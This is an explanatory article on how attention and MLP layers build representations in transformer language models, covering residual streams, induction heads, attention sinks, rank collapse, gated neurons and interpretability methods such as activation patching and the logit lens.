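# How attention and MLP layers build up representations in transformer language models

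## Background: how a transformer layer updates its vectors

A transformer is a neural network that represents each item in a sequence as a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises those vectors in a series of layers. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Most large language models since then have been "decoder-only" transformers, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it.

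Each transformer layer contains two blocks: attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), often called the feed-forward layer. Attention lets the vector at one position in the text draw on vectors at other positions. The MLP applies the same nonlinear function to each vector separately. People usually summarize this by saying that attention moves information and the MLP processes it, though how accurate that is depends partly on how the two blocks connect.

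### From a sentence to a prediction

A competent model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words. The model splits less common words into pieces. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026), a paper on a teaching tool that shows a model's internals in the browser, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

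Each position in the sequence holds one token and has its own vector. The vector's starting values come from the embedding matrix, a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry, and the choice of row depends only on the token. In Barolo's example, "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but the two vectors are very different by the end. Early transformers also added a vector for the position at this stage. Most current models introduce word order inside the attention block instead, so the vector for the last token of the Colosseum prompt encodes only the token "of" when it enters the first layer, with no information about Rome, buildings or cities.

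The running vector at a position is called its residual stream. Every block in every layer adds a vector to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the result into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For the model to predict "Rome" as the next token, the final vector at "of" must produce a higher logit for "Rome" than for any other entry.

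The model makes such a prediction at every position, including what follows "The" and what follows "The Colosseum is". Only the last prediction is used to write new text. To get a second word, the software adds the first predicted word to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

### The two steps of a layer

Write h for the residual stream at one position as it enters a layer. In the standard arrangement the layer computes:

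h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

The result, h″, goes into the next layer. The notation omits the normalised vectors of other positions, which attention also uses to compute its output at one position. The intermediate h′ is the merged vector, which holds what the position already had plus what attention added from other positions.

The normalisation step, Norm, rescales each position's vector separately, which keeps the blocks' inputs at a steady size even as the sum in the stream grows. It works on a copy, so h itself passes along unscaled. The 2017 design normalised after each addition, but normalising first is now far more common among leading models, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Papers on model internals often leave Norm out of their equations to keep the algebra simple,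 as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) does.

Attention is the only operation that reads other positions. Normalisation, the MLP and the unembedding all work on one vector at a time. Without attention blocks, a current model's prediction after "of" would depend on that word alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a model with no layers can at best learn which tokens tend to follow each token.

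In attention, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position before attention computes its weights, which makes those weights exactly zero. In the example, "city" comes after "Colosseum", so whatever the model computes about the building at the pieces of "Colosseum" cannot depend on "city" or any other later word. The stream at "of" can draw on everything before it.

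Attention in layer 10 reads the streams at other positions as they are at the start of that layer. If the MLP in layer 9 adds useful information at "Colosseum", the final position can read it in layer 10 at the earliest.

Both equations add an update to the old vector, so the final vector at a position in a 44-layer model is the sum of 89 vectors: the embedding, 44 attention updates and 44 MLP updates. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Researchers say that a block "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, and "writes to" it when it adds its update. Information that a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units do this, including MLP neurons whose output vector points almost directly opposite to their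 input vector.

The MLP typically holds two thirds of a layer's parameters, and attention holds the other third. If the stream has d dimensions, attention in the basic design uses four matrices of d² numbers each (for queries, keys, values and outputs), or 4d² in total. The MLP uses two matrices, one leading into a hidden layer of neurons and one leading out. The hidden layer typically has 4d neurons, so these two matrices together hold 8d² numbers.

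These proportions fit GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model that Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. With 44 layers and a stream of 6,144 numbers, the formula gives about 6.6 billion parameters for attention and 13.3 billion for the MLPs. The total matches the 19.9 billion that Black and colleagues report outside the embeddings. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which has a third matrix. This would raise the MLP's share to three quarters if the hidden width stayed the same.

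Many current models, including DeepSeek-V3, replace the single MLP in most layers with several smaller ones called experts. A small routing network picks a few experts for each token, so most of the layer's parameters are not used for any given token.

### Sequential and parallel layouts

The equations above describe the sequential layout, in which the MLP receives the merged vector h′. Some models use a parallel layout instead:

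h″ = h + Attention(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))

In a parallel layer, the attention and MLP blocks read the same input, and the layer adds both updates at the end. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models all work this way. Despite their modest performance, the Pythia models are important because they are widely studied and their makers released 154 checkpoints from each model's training.

The parallel layout was meant to increase speed. A large model's matrices are split across several chips, which have to exchange partial results after each block. Running the attention and MLP blocks side by side reduces these exchanges from two per layer to one. Black and colleagues report that this raised throughput by 15 percent in an earlier code base, with comparable loss early in training. *Pythia* (2023) adopts the layout for the same reason and states that it does not harm performance.

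The difference between parallel and sequential models matters more for studying how attention and MLPs work together than benchmark scores suggest. In a parallel model, information that attention gathers in layer 5 first reaches an MLP in layer 6. The first layer's MLP never receives any context, so its output is a fixed function of the token, in effect an extension of the embedding table. The last attention block's update goes to the readout without passing through an MLP. Switching off attention in one layer changes the input to that layer's MLP in a sequential model, but not in a parallel model such as Pythia.

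### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the subject being a landmark in Rome. Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the residual stream. The dot product of a vector with that direction, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, measures how strongly the vector expresses the feature. This picture suits the architecture because both blocks take their input from the stream through matrix multiplications, which are batches of dot products. The architecture gives no reason to expect individual entries of the vector to mean anything, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix attached to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

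A space of 6,144 dimensions has room for only 6,144 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Two directions picked at random in that space typically overlap by about 1/√6144, or 0.013, so a block reading one feature would pick up roughly 1.3 percent of the other as noise. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition.

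The stream is crowded enough to need something like superposition. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above contain just as many. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. However, both ideas are working assumptions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), classifies them as hypotheses.

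### Methods for looking inside

The directions in a trained model's vector space are unlabeled, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what information a vector holds and which blocks matter.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the model's vectors. Early probing work, which Barez and colleagues say peaked in 2016–2019, tested whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be read from a layer's vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it, because a classifier can rely on patterns that play no part in the model's own computation.

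*Ablation* removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. It shows which components a behaviour depends on, but it can understate the dependence. When researchers disable certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), "backup" heads take over part of their function. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which the backup heads compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

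*Activation patching* is more selective. The experimenter saves an internal vector while running the model on one prompt, then overwrites the matching vector during a run on a second prompt. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model answers "Rome" to a prompt about the Colosseum. When the experimenter inserts the layer-20 vector from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris", so that vector was enough to carry the landmark's identity into the new context. Patching between similar prompts reveals only what differs between them, not what they share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

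The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary two-part mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron responds to the combination by raising the probability of "Prize". Patching the head's output from the correct run into a run on random words does not restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but patching in the neuron's output does. In the other direction, patching either component's output from the random-word run into the correct run breaks the answer. The first test finds components that are sufficient to produce the answer and the second finds those that are necessary, so a researcher who ran only the first would miss the attention head.

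Even careful patching gives results that hold only for the kind of prompts tested. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot establish whether its effect would persist if another component changed. In the one GPT-2 circuit where they tested this directly, the effect changed by a median of only 2.6 percent of its typical size. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often produce vectors unlike any the model would form by itself. Such vectors can activate normally inactive pathways, so the result may seem to confirm a mechanism the model does not use.

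The *logit lens* applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if all later updates were zero. It shows which next token would be ranked highest at that point, but misses information that the model has not yet converted into the form of an output. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third in the vector that switched the answer to "Paris". The lens hardly works on some models. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top-ranked token was often the input token.

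Belrose and colleagues devised the *tuned lens* as a remedy. It adds a learned correction for each layer, made up of a matrix and an offset that are trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The resulting predictions are much more accurate, and the directions that most influence the tuned lens also tend to influence the model itself. But because the correction is trained to predict the final output, an early "Rome" shows only that the answer is predictable from the vector at that depth. The model's answer may still depend on what later layers compute.

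Some papers number layers from one and others from zero, so "layer 20" can mean the twentieth layer or the twenty-first. Heimersheim and Nanda write L0H0 for the first head of the first layer. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a diagram in which L15H0 is the first head of the fifteenth layer, which numbers heads from zero but layers from one. An error of one layer matters little in a model with 80 layers but matters more in GPT-2 small, which has 12. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of all layers. For example, layer 6 of 12 and layer 22 of 44 are both at 50 percent.

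## How attention gathers and sums information from other positions

GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, and larger models often have many more. For every position, each head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, then sums information from them in proportion to the weights. When a head gives a position a large weight, researchers say it "attends to" that position. Each head has its own matrices, so one can attend to the previous word while another in the same layer attends to a matching name hundreds of words back.

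### One head, step by step

From here on, x_j stands for the normalised residual stream at position j, and h numbers the heads. A head computes its output for position i in six steps:

1. Multiply x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query vector.
2. Multiply x_j by a matrix W_K for every position j up to and including i. This gives each position a key vector.
3. Take the dot product of the query with each key and divide it by the square root of the vectors' length. The results are the scores.
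4. Apply softmax to the scores: raise e to the power of each one and divide by the total. The results are the weights, which are positive and sum to 1.
5. Multiply each x_j by a matrix W_V to get a value vector, and add up the values in proportion to their weights.
6. Multiply this sum by a matrix W_O, which converts it back to the full width of the stream.

Queries, keys and values often have only 64 or 128 entries, so a head can copy just a small part of what a residual stream with thousands of dimensions holds.

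The block's update is the sum of its heads' outputs. The 2017 transformer paper instead stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, because cutting the large matrix into one slice per head gives the same total. The whole update at position i is therefore:

update(i) = Σ_h Σ_j weight(h,i,j) · W_O W_V x_j

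Here h runs over the heads, each with its own W_O and W_V, and j runs over the positions from the first to i.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

W_O and W_V appear in the formula only as a product, so Elhage and colleagues treat them as a single output-value map, which determines what a source position contributes if the head attends to it. W_Q and W_K also appear only as a product, because the score is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j divided by the square root from step 3. This query-key map determines the attention weights. The two maps share no parameters, so training can adjust where a head attends separately from what it copies.

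If a researcher saves the attention weights from one run of the model and fixes them at those values in a second run, the update in the second run is linear in the normalised inputs. Doubling x_j doubles what position j contributes, and the contributions of different positions add together. Attention is not linear in an ordinary run, because changing x_j also changes the weights.

Separate maps limit what a head can do, because what it copies from a word cannot depend on the word it is attending from. In small one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep", which helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

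The query-key map can also show why a head attends where it does. If the stream is a sum of features, the attention score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, rank these terms by size to find the pairs that contribute most to a head's attention. A few dimensions often seem to be enough to explain where a head attends. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, trace attention to low-dimensional features that some components write and others read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* attributes high scores to queries and keys that align in small, interpretable subspaces.

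The formula so far does not depend on word order. Most current models add information about order at step 3 by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on its position. The score then depends on the distance between the two positions as well as their content.

### A worked example: "New York"

This example ignores normalisation and assumes that the stream at each word starts with one unit of a feature for that word, either "this word is New" or "this word is York". At "York", an imaginary head gives "New" a score of 2 and "York" a score of 0. Its output-value map turns "this word is New" into one unit of "the previous word is New", and "this word is York" into zero.

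| Source | Score | e^score | Weight | After the output-value map | Contribution at "York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 1 × "the previous word is New" | 0.88 × "the previous word is New" |
| "York" | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The residual connection adds the result to the vector already at "York". The sum therefore holds 1 unit of "this word is York" and 0.88 units of "the previous word is New". Before this step, the vector was the same as for any other "York", including the one in "Duke of York".

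The output-value map just copies the identity of "New" into a separate direction and has no access to word order. That direction means "the previous word" only because this head reliably attends one position back.

Only the differences between scores affect the weights, since adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Each position's weight also depends on how many other positions there are. If 100 other positions had a score of 0, rather than just one, a score of 2 would give "New" a weight of only 0.07. To keep its weight at 0.88, its score would have to be about 6.6. Heads that pick out one word from a long text therefore need a large gap between that word's score and the others.

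### What a weighted sum loses

A head's output is a single vector, with no record of which source supplied which part. For example, a first-layer head that gives "dog" and "man" equal weight and copies the identity of each would produce the same vector at the full stop of "Dog bites man." and "Man bites dog." Scores that depend on position can prevent this by giving the two words different weights. The causal mask also helps in later layers, because by then each word's vector can hold information about the words before it but not the words after it.

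Counts are also hard to recover. Because the weights sum to 1, ten identical value vectors average to the same result as one. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that a transformer with neither a causal mask nor positional information cannot count its tokens. For models that have both, they prove a weaker result. If the positional information fades to zero with distance, the final vectors for a sequence and for a copy with the last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so at some length rounding erases the difference.

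Barbero and colleagues observed this in Gemma 7B. When they asked it to count the ones in two strings that differed by a single digit, the final vectors were nearly identical at the model's precision by a length of about 50. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long run of ones that ended in a zero, and at around 300 digits it began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first. This fits their analysis, because information from an early token can reach the final position by many more routes through intermediate positions. Current models still compute weighted averages, but they may fail at different lengths from these 2024 models.

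Having several heads limits the loss. One head can attend to "dog" and write "the subject is dog", while another attends to "man" and writes "the object is man". If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, later blocks can read each feature separately even though the stream holds only their sum. The stream has plenty of room for this, since a head typically works with between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's dimensions. But a feature need not belong to a single head. In its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic describes a tool that models each feature as moving between positions through a weighted combination of several heads' attention patterns.

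### Previous-token and induction heads

Heads in later layers read streams that earlier heads have changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds by whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, keys or values.

In composition through values, one head moves information that an earlier head has already moved. If a previous-token head copies a word's identity forward one position and a head in the next layer copies the result forward one more, the identity has moved two positions. This kind of composition had little effect in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, though they suspected it would matter more in larger models. Composition through keys mattered much more because it produces induction heads.

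If a text mentions "New York" and later contains "New" again, "York" is a good guess for the next word. A single attention layer has no direct way to find it because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the earlier "York" and the second "New" share no information at first. A one-layer model can still raise the probability of "York", but only if it learned during training that "York" tends to follow "New".

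With two layers, the model can predict the next token from what followed the same word earlier in the text. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes "the previous word is New" at "York", as in the worked example. In the second, an induction head at the later "New" forms its query from the feature "this word is New". Its keys come from the features that record each position's previous word, so the query matches the key at "York" and "York" gets a large weight. The head's output-value map then copies the identity of "York" in a form that raises the logit for "York".

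The same matrices do this for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and its output must raise the logits of the tokens it attends to.

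Even in the simplest known case, a two-layer model studied by Elhage and colleagues, two of the induction heads draw on both a previous-token head and a head that attends to the last several tokens. They originally reported that the induction heads depended only on the previous-token head, but later found and corrected a bug in the code behind one diagram.

Training experiments support the two-step account. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, a 2026 paper on a synthetic copying task, previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second formed simultaneously, just as the loss dropped. Single-layer models failed the task.

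In larger models, the evidence comes mostly from ablation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task.

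*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar result for models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. In each, removing three to six induction heads together reduced performance much more than removing random heads from the same layers. However, the larger models had little performance to lose. Each pair of random tokens appeared only once before the model had to complete it, and Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE were right only 1 to 5 percent of the time even with no heads removed. Removing induction heads also tests only the second of the two steps, not whether these heads depend on previous-token heads.

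The two steps need not be in neighbouring layers, since information stays in the stream until something removes it. In the model that *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines, the previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads are in layer 12. That model compresses attention by computing keys and values from one shared, smaller vector. The paper suggests but does not establish that this compression pushes the induction heads into the same layer.

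The two kinds of head also differ in how much they depend on the particular text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their behaviour departs from predictions based on average statistics over a large body of text. Three induction heads are among the top twenty, and the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom. This makes sense because a previous-token head attends one position back in any text, whereas the position an induction head attends to depends on what has been repeated.

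Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which they define as the general improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. They rate their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only correlational in large models. Barez and colleagues write that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models while the core principle stays the same.

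Kamath and colleagues found such a mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A group of heads first writes "last token was Aunt" at "Sally". These heads do the job of previous-token heads, but their attention scores come mainly from a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". The analysis leaves out the effect of position, which probably also contributes. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

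To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where they fed into the keys of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

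In a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", two kinds of feature match contribute to the same attention scores. After the second "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" matches the feature for "token after Mary" at "Sue", which is the standard induction rule. The features for an aunt's or uncle's name also match each other. A large model can therefore combine induction with other kinds of matching.

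### Large weights with small contributions

Position j contributes weight(h,i,j) · W_O W_V x_j to the output of head h at position i. Because W_O W_V x_j can be very small, a high attention weight does not always mean that much information comes from position j. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of the whole product.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, an older model in which each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of each segment. These tokens turned out to contribute little, because their vectors after the output-value map are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the token that ends a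 segment but −0.06 for ordinary words, so short vectors offset large weights mainly where there is nothing useful to copy.

Common words also contribute less than rare ones, and again the attention weights do not show this. A word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. In a German–English translation model, vector lengths were also a more accurate guide than attention weights to which German word corresponded to which English one.

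Decoder-only models behave similarly. Softmax forces each head to distribute a total weight of 1 even when no position is relevant. In the "New York" example, the head at "New" can attend only to "New" itself, so it would write "the previous word is New" there even though that is false. Real inputs often begin with a special start token, and Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads that find no match attend to this token and add almost nothing. In Pythia 410M and the models of about a billion parameters that Xu tested, at least 70 percent of heads attend mainly to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

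A contribution's length is a better guide than its attention weight, but two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long contribution has no effect if no later block reads it. Neither measure traces information to its origin. An induction head attends to "York" because of information that came from "New", and that head's attention map alone would not show this.

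### Rank collapse

Repeatedly averaging vectors tends to make them more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, prove that a network made only of attention layers, with no residual connections or MLPs, can drive all positions towards the same vector. They call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank 1.

Let r measure how much the vectors differ from the single vector that best fits them all, so that r = 0 means every position holds the same vector. For L layers with H heads each, Dong and colleagues show that:

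r(L) ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r(0)^(3^L), where c = 4βH/√d

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and β is an upper limit on the size of the weight matrices. The difference after each layer is at most c times the cube of the difference before it. With c = 0.5 and a starting difference of 0.9, the difference is at most 0.36 after one layer, 0.024 after two and 0.000007 after three. The fall accelerates because similar vectors produce similar attention weights, which make the next set of averages more similar.

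The formula guarantees collapse only if c · r(0)² is below 1, which requires small weight matrices or positions that are already fairly alike. Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside this range in their experiments.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that the proof also requires every position to be able to attend to every other. They extend the result to causal masks, where the first position can attend only to itself and the others drift towards it. However, the guaranteed convergence is much slower. Each layer multiplies the limit by 1 − ε, where ε is the smallest weight that any position gives to one it can read. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ε cannot exceed 0.001, so the limit shrinks by only about 4 percent over 44 layers. The theorem shows the direction of attention's effect, but it does not by itself predict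 that a real model would collapse.

Residual connections are the main protection against this collapse, because they add each position's own vector back after every block. Dong and colleagues show that, with residual connections, infinitely many weight settings keep the differences between positions from shrinking at any depth. MLPs can slow the collapse by stretching small differences between vectors. Wu and colleagues constructed output-value maps for which normalised attention keeps the positions apart, disproving Dong and colleagues' argument that normalisation makes no difference.

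When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors quickly converged in all three. Leaving the MLPs in place did not seem to help. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a fair test of the MLPs, because without residual connections the MLPs received inputs very different from those in training.

Complete models show a partial version of the effect. *ShiftRAG* (2026) finds that the vectors at different positions become more alike in the late layers of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) finds that many of the vectors in GPT-2 Medium come to point in the same direction, but others stay distinct. Neither result shows that averaging by attention is the cause. Full collapse is possible even in a standard decoder, as in *Force without transmission*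 (2026), where researchers deliberately drove small models with 12 and 24 layers into it during training.

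## What the MLP does with the merged vector

In "New York", attention leaves the vector at "York" with two features, "this word is York" and "the previous word is New". Because the MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly, it can combine the two into a new feature that later blocks can read directly. Without that feature, a later block could add its readings of the two, but the same total could result from both being present or from one being strongly present.

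### The MLP as a sum over neurons

Let x be the normalised merged vector at one position. Each neuron i has a read vector r_i, a write vector w_i and often a bias b_i, which is a fixed number. The MLP computes its update in three steps:

1. For each neuron, take the dot product of x with r_i and add b_i. The result is the pre-activation.
2. Apply a nonlinear function f to it. The result is the neuron's activation.
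3. Multiply each write vector by its neuron's activation and add up the products.

As a formula:

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(r_i · x + b_i) w_i

The read vectors are the rows of the MLP's first matrix, and the write vectors are the columns of its second. Without f, the two matrices would combine into a single linear map. The simplest choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth curve that stays close to ReLU but dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. In GPT-2 small, each layer's sum has 3,072 terms.

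The merged vector is also a sum, so a neuron's dot product with it splits into one term for each earlier component that wrote to the stream. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) uses this to find which components a neuron depends on. Most of the dot products between a neuron's read vector and the write vectors of earlier layers are close to zero, so most earlier components have almost no direct influence on it. The paper ranks components by the size of this dot product multiplied by how much the component's activation varies between inputs, because a component that always contributes the same amount only shifts the neuron's bias.

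### The second half of the "New York" example

Suppose a ReLU neuron reads both features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1.5. Its write vector is one unit of a new feature, "New York".

| Text | "the previous word is New" | "this word is York" | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New York" | 0.88 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "Duke of York" | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "New Jersey" | 0.88 | 0 | −0.62 | 0 |
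| "Duke of Kent" | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The neuron therefore adds 0.38 units of "New York" to the stream when both parts are present, and nothing otherwise. The two original features stay in the stream alongside the new one.

No linear map can do this. A linear map L satisfies L(0.88, 1) = L(0.88, 0) + L(0, 1), so if it outputs zero for "New Jersey" and for "Duke of York", it also outputs zero for "New York". Adding a constant does not help, because the output for "Duke of Kent" is zero only if the constant is zero.

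The bias also filters out noise, because the small overlaps between nearly perpendicular features are far too weak to push "Duke of York" over the threshold. But it means the neuron needs a strong signal from attention. If 100 competing positions reduce the weight on "New" to 0.07, as in the earlier calculation, the pre-activation is −0.43 and the neuron writes nothing.

### Gated neurons

Most current models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons, list OLMo and Llama among the models that use a version called SwiGLU. With g_i for the second read vector, called the gate vector, the formula becomes:

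MLP(x) = Σ_i Swish(g_i · x) (r_i · x) w_i

Here Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), another smooth approximation of ReLU. Gemma's version uses GELU in its place.

A gated neuron can detect "New York" without a bias. If its gate vector reads "the previous word is New" and r_i reads "this word is York", its activation is Swish(0.88) × 1, or about 0.62. If either feature is missing, its factor is zero, and so is the activation. An attention score is also a product of two readings, but they usually come from vectors at different positions, whereas a gated neuron takes both from the same vector. The gated neuron also has no sharp threshold, so with an attention weight of only 0.07 on "New", it would still write 0.04 units of "New York".

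Multiplication also allows a neuron to subtract its write vector, because the activation is negative when the gate reading is positive and the other reading is negative. Swish can go below zero, with a minimum of about −0.28, so two negative readings can produce a small positive activation. The four combinations of signs can correspond to quite different functions.

One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has a write vector close to the output direction for "again". Gerstner and Schütze found that 67.7 percent of its activations combined a positive gate reading with a negative input reading, and that the strongest of these mostly came before words such as "meanwhile" and "instead". The link to "again" appeared only in the 17 percent of activations where both readings were negative. These often occurred at words such as "once", where "again" was a plausible next word, and the neuron then raised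 its probability. A researcher who looked only at the neuron's largest activations would miss this effect.

In most gated neurons, the two read vectors are nearly perpendicular. They can still relate to the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1), on a scale from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) call this use of two different readings for one concept "double checking" in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. One late neuron in OLMo-7B raises the probability of "well" when both readings indicate that it is likely, for example after "Oh". Requiring two positive readings makes the neuron more selective, because it restricts the main response to a quarter of the plane instead of half.

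### The key-value memory reading

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed an influential interpretation of the sum over neurons as the output of a key-value memory. Such a memory compares an input with stored keys and returns a mixture of the corresponding values, weighted by how well each key matches. In an MLP, the read vectors correspond to the keys and the write vectors to the values. Attention also has keys and values, but it computes them anew from each text, while an MLP's are fixed after training. Unlike attention weights, neuron activations don't have to sum to 1, and any number of neurons can respond at once.

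If this idea is right, each read vector should match a recognisable kind of text. To test this, Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They chose ten neurons at random from each layer and searched the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6 per neuron. The patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the sentence beginnings.

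In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more patterns were semantic, and one neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows that shared few words. Deleting the last token from a neuron's strongest examples changed its activation less in the upper layers, which supported the difference without relying on annotators.

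The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each write vector by the output embeddings to find the next token it favoured most, then compared this with the token that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement then rose to only 3.5 percent, though this is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. In the best cases, neurons do seem to look up the next word. One write vector in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next word in 92 percent of that neuron's top 50 examples, including one that ended "owing in large".

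Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked instead for groups of words that a write vector promotes. One GPT-2 neuron favoured "which", "whose" and "whom", and another favoured "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators examined the 30 top tokens of sampled write vectors and could assign 37 percent of the tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 55.1 percent in the Wikipedia model. They also saw patterns in the word lists from random vectors, but much less often, assigning 16 and 22.7 percent of those tokens to a concept.

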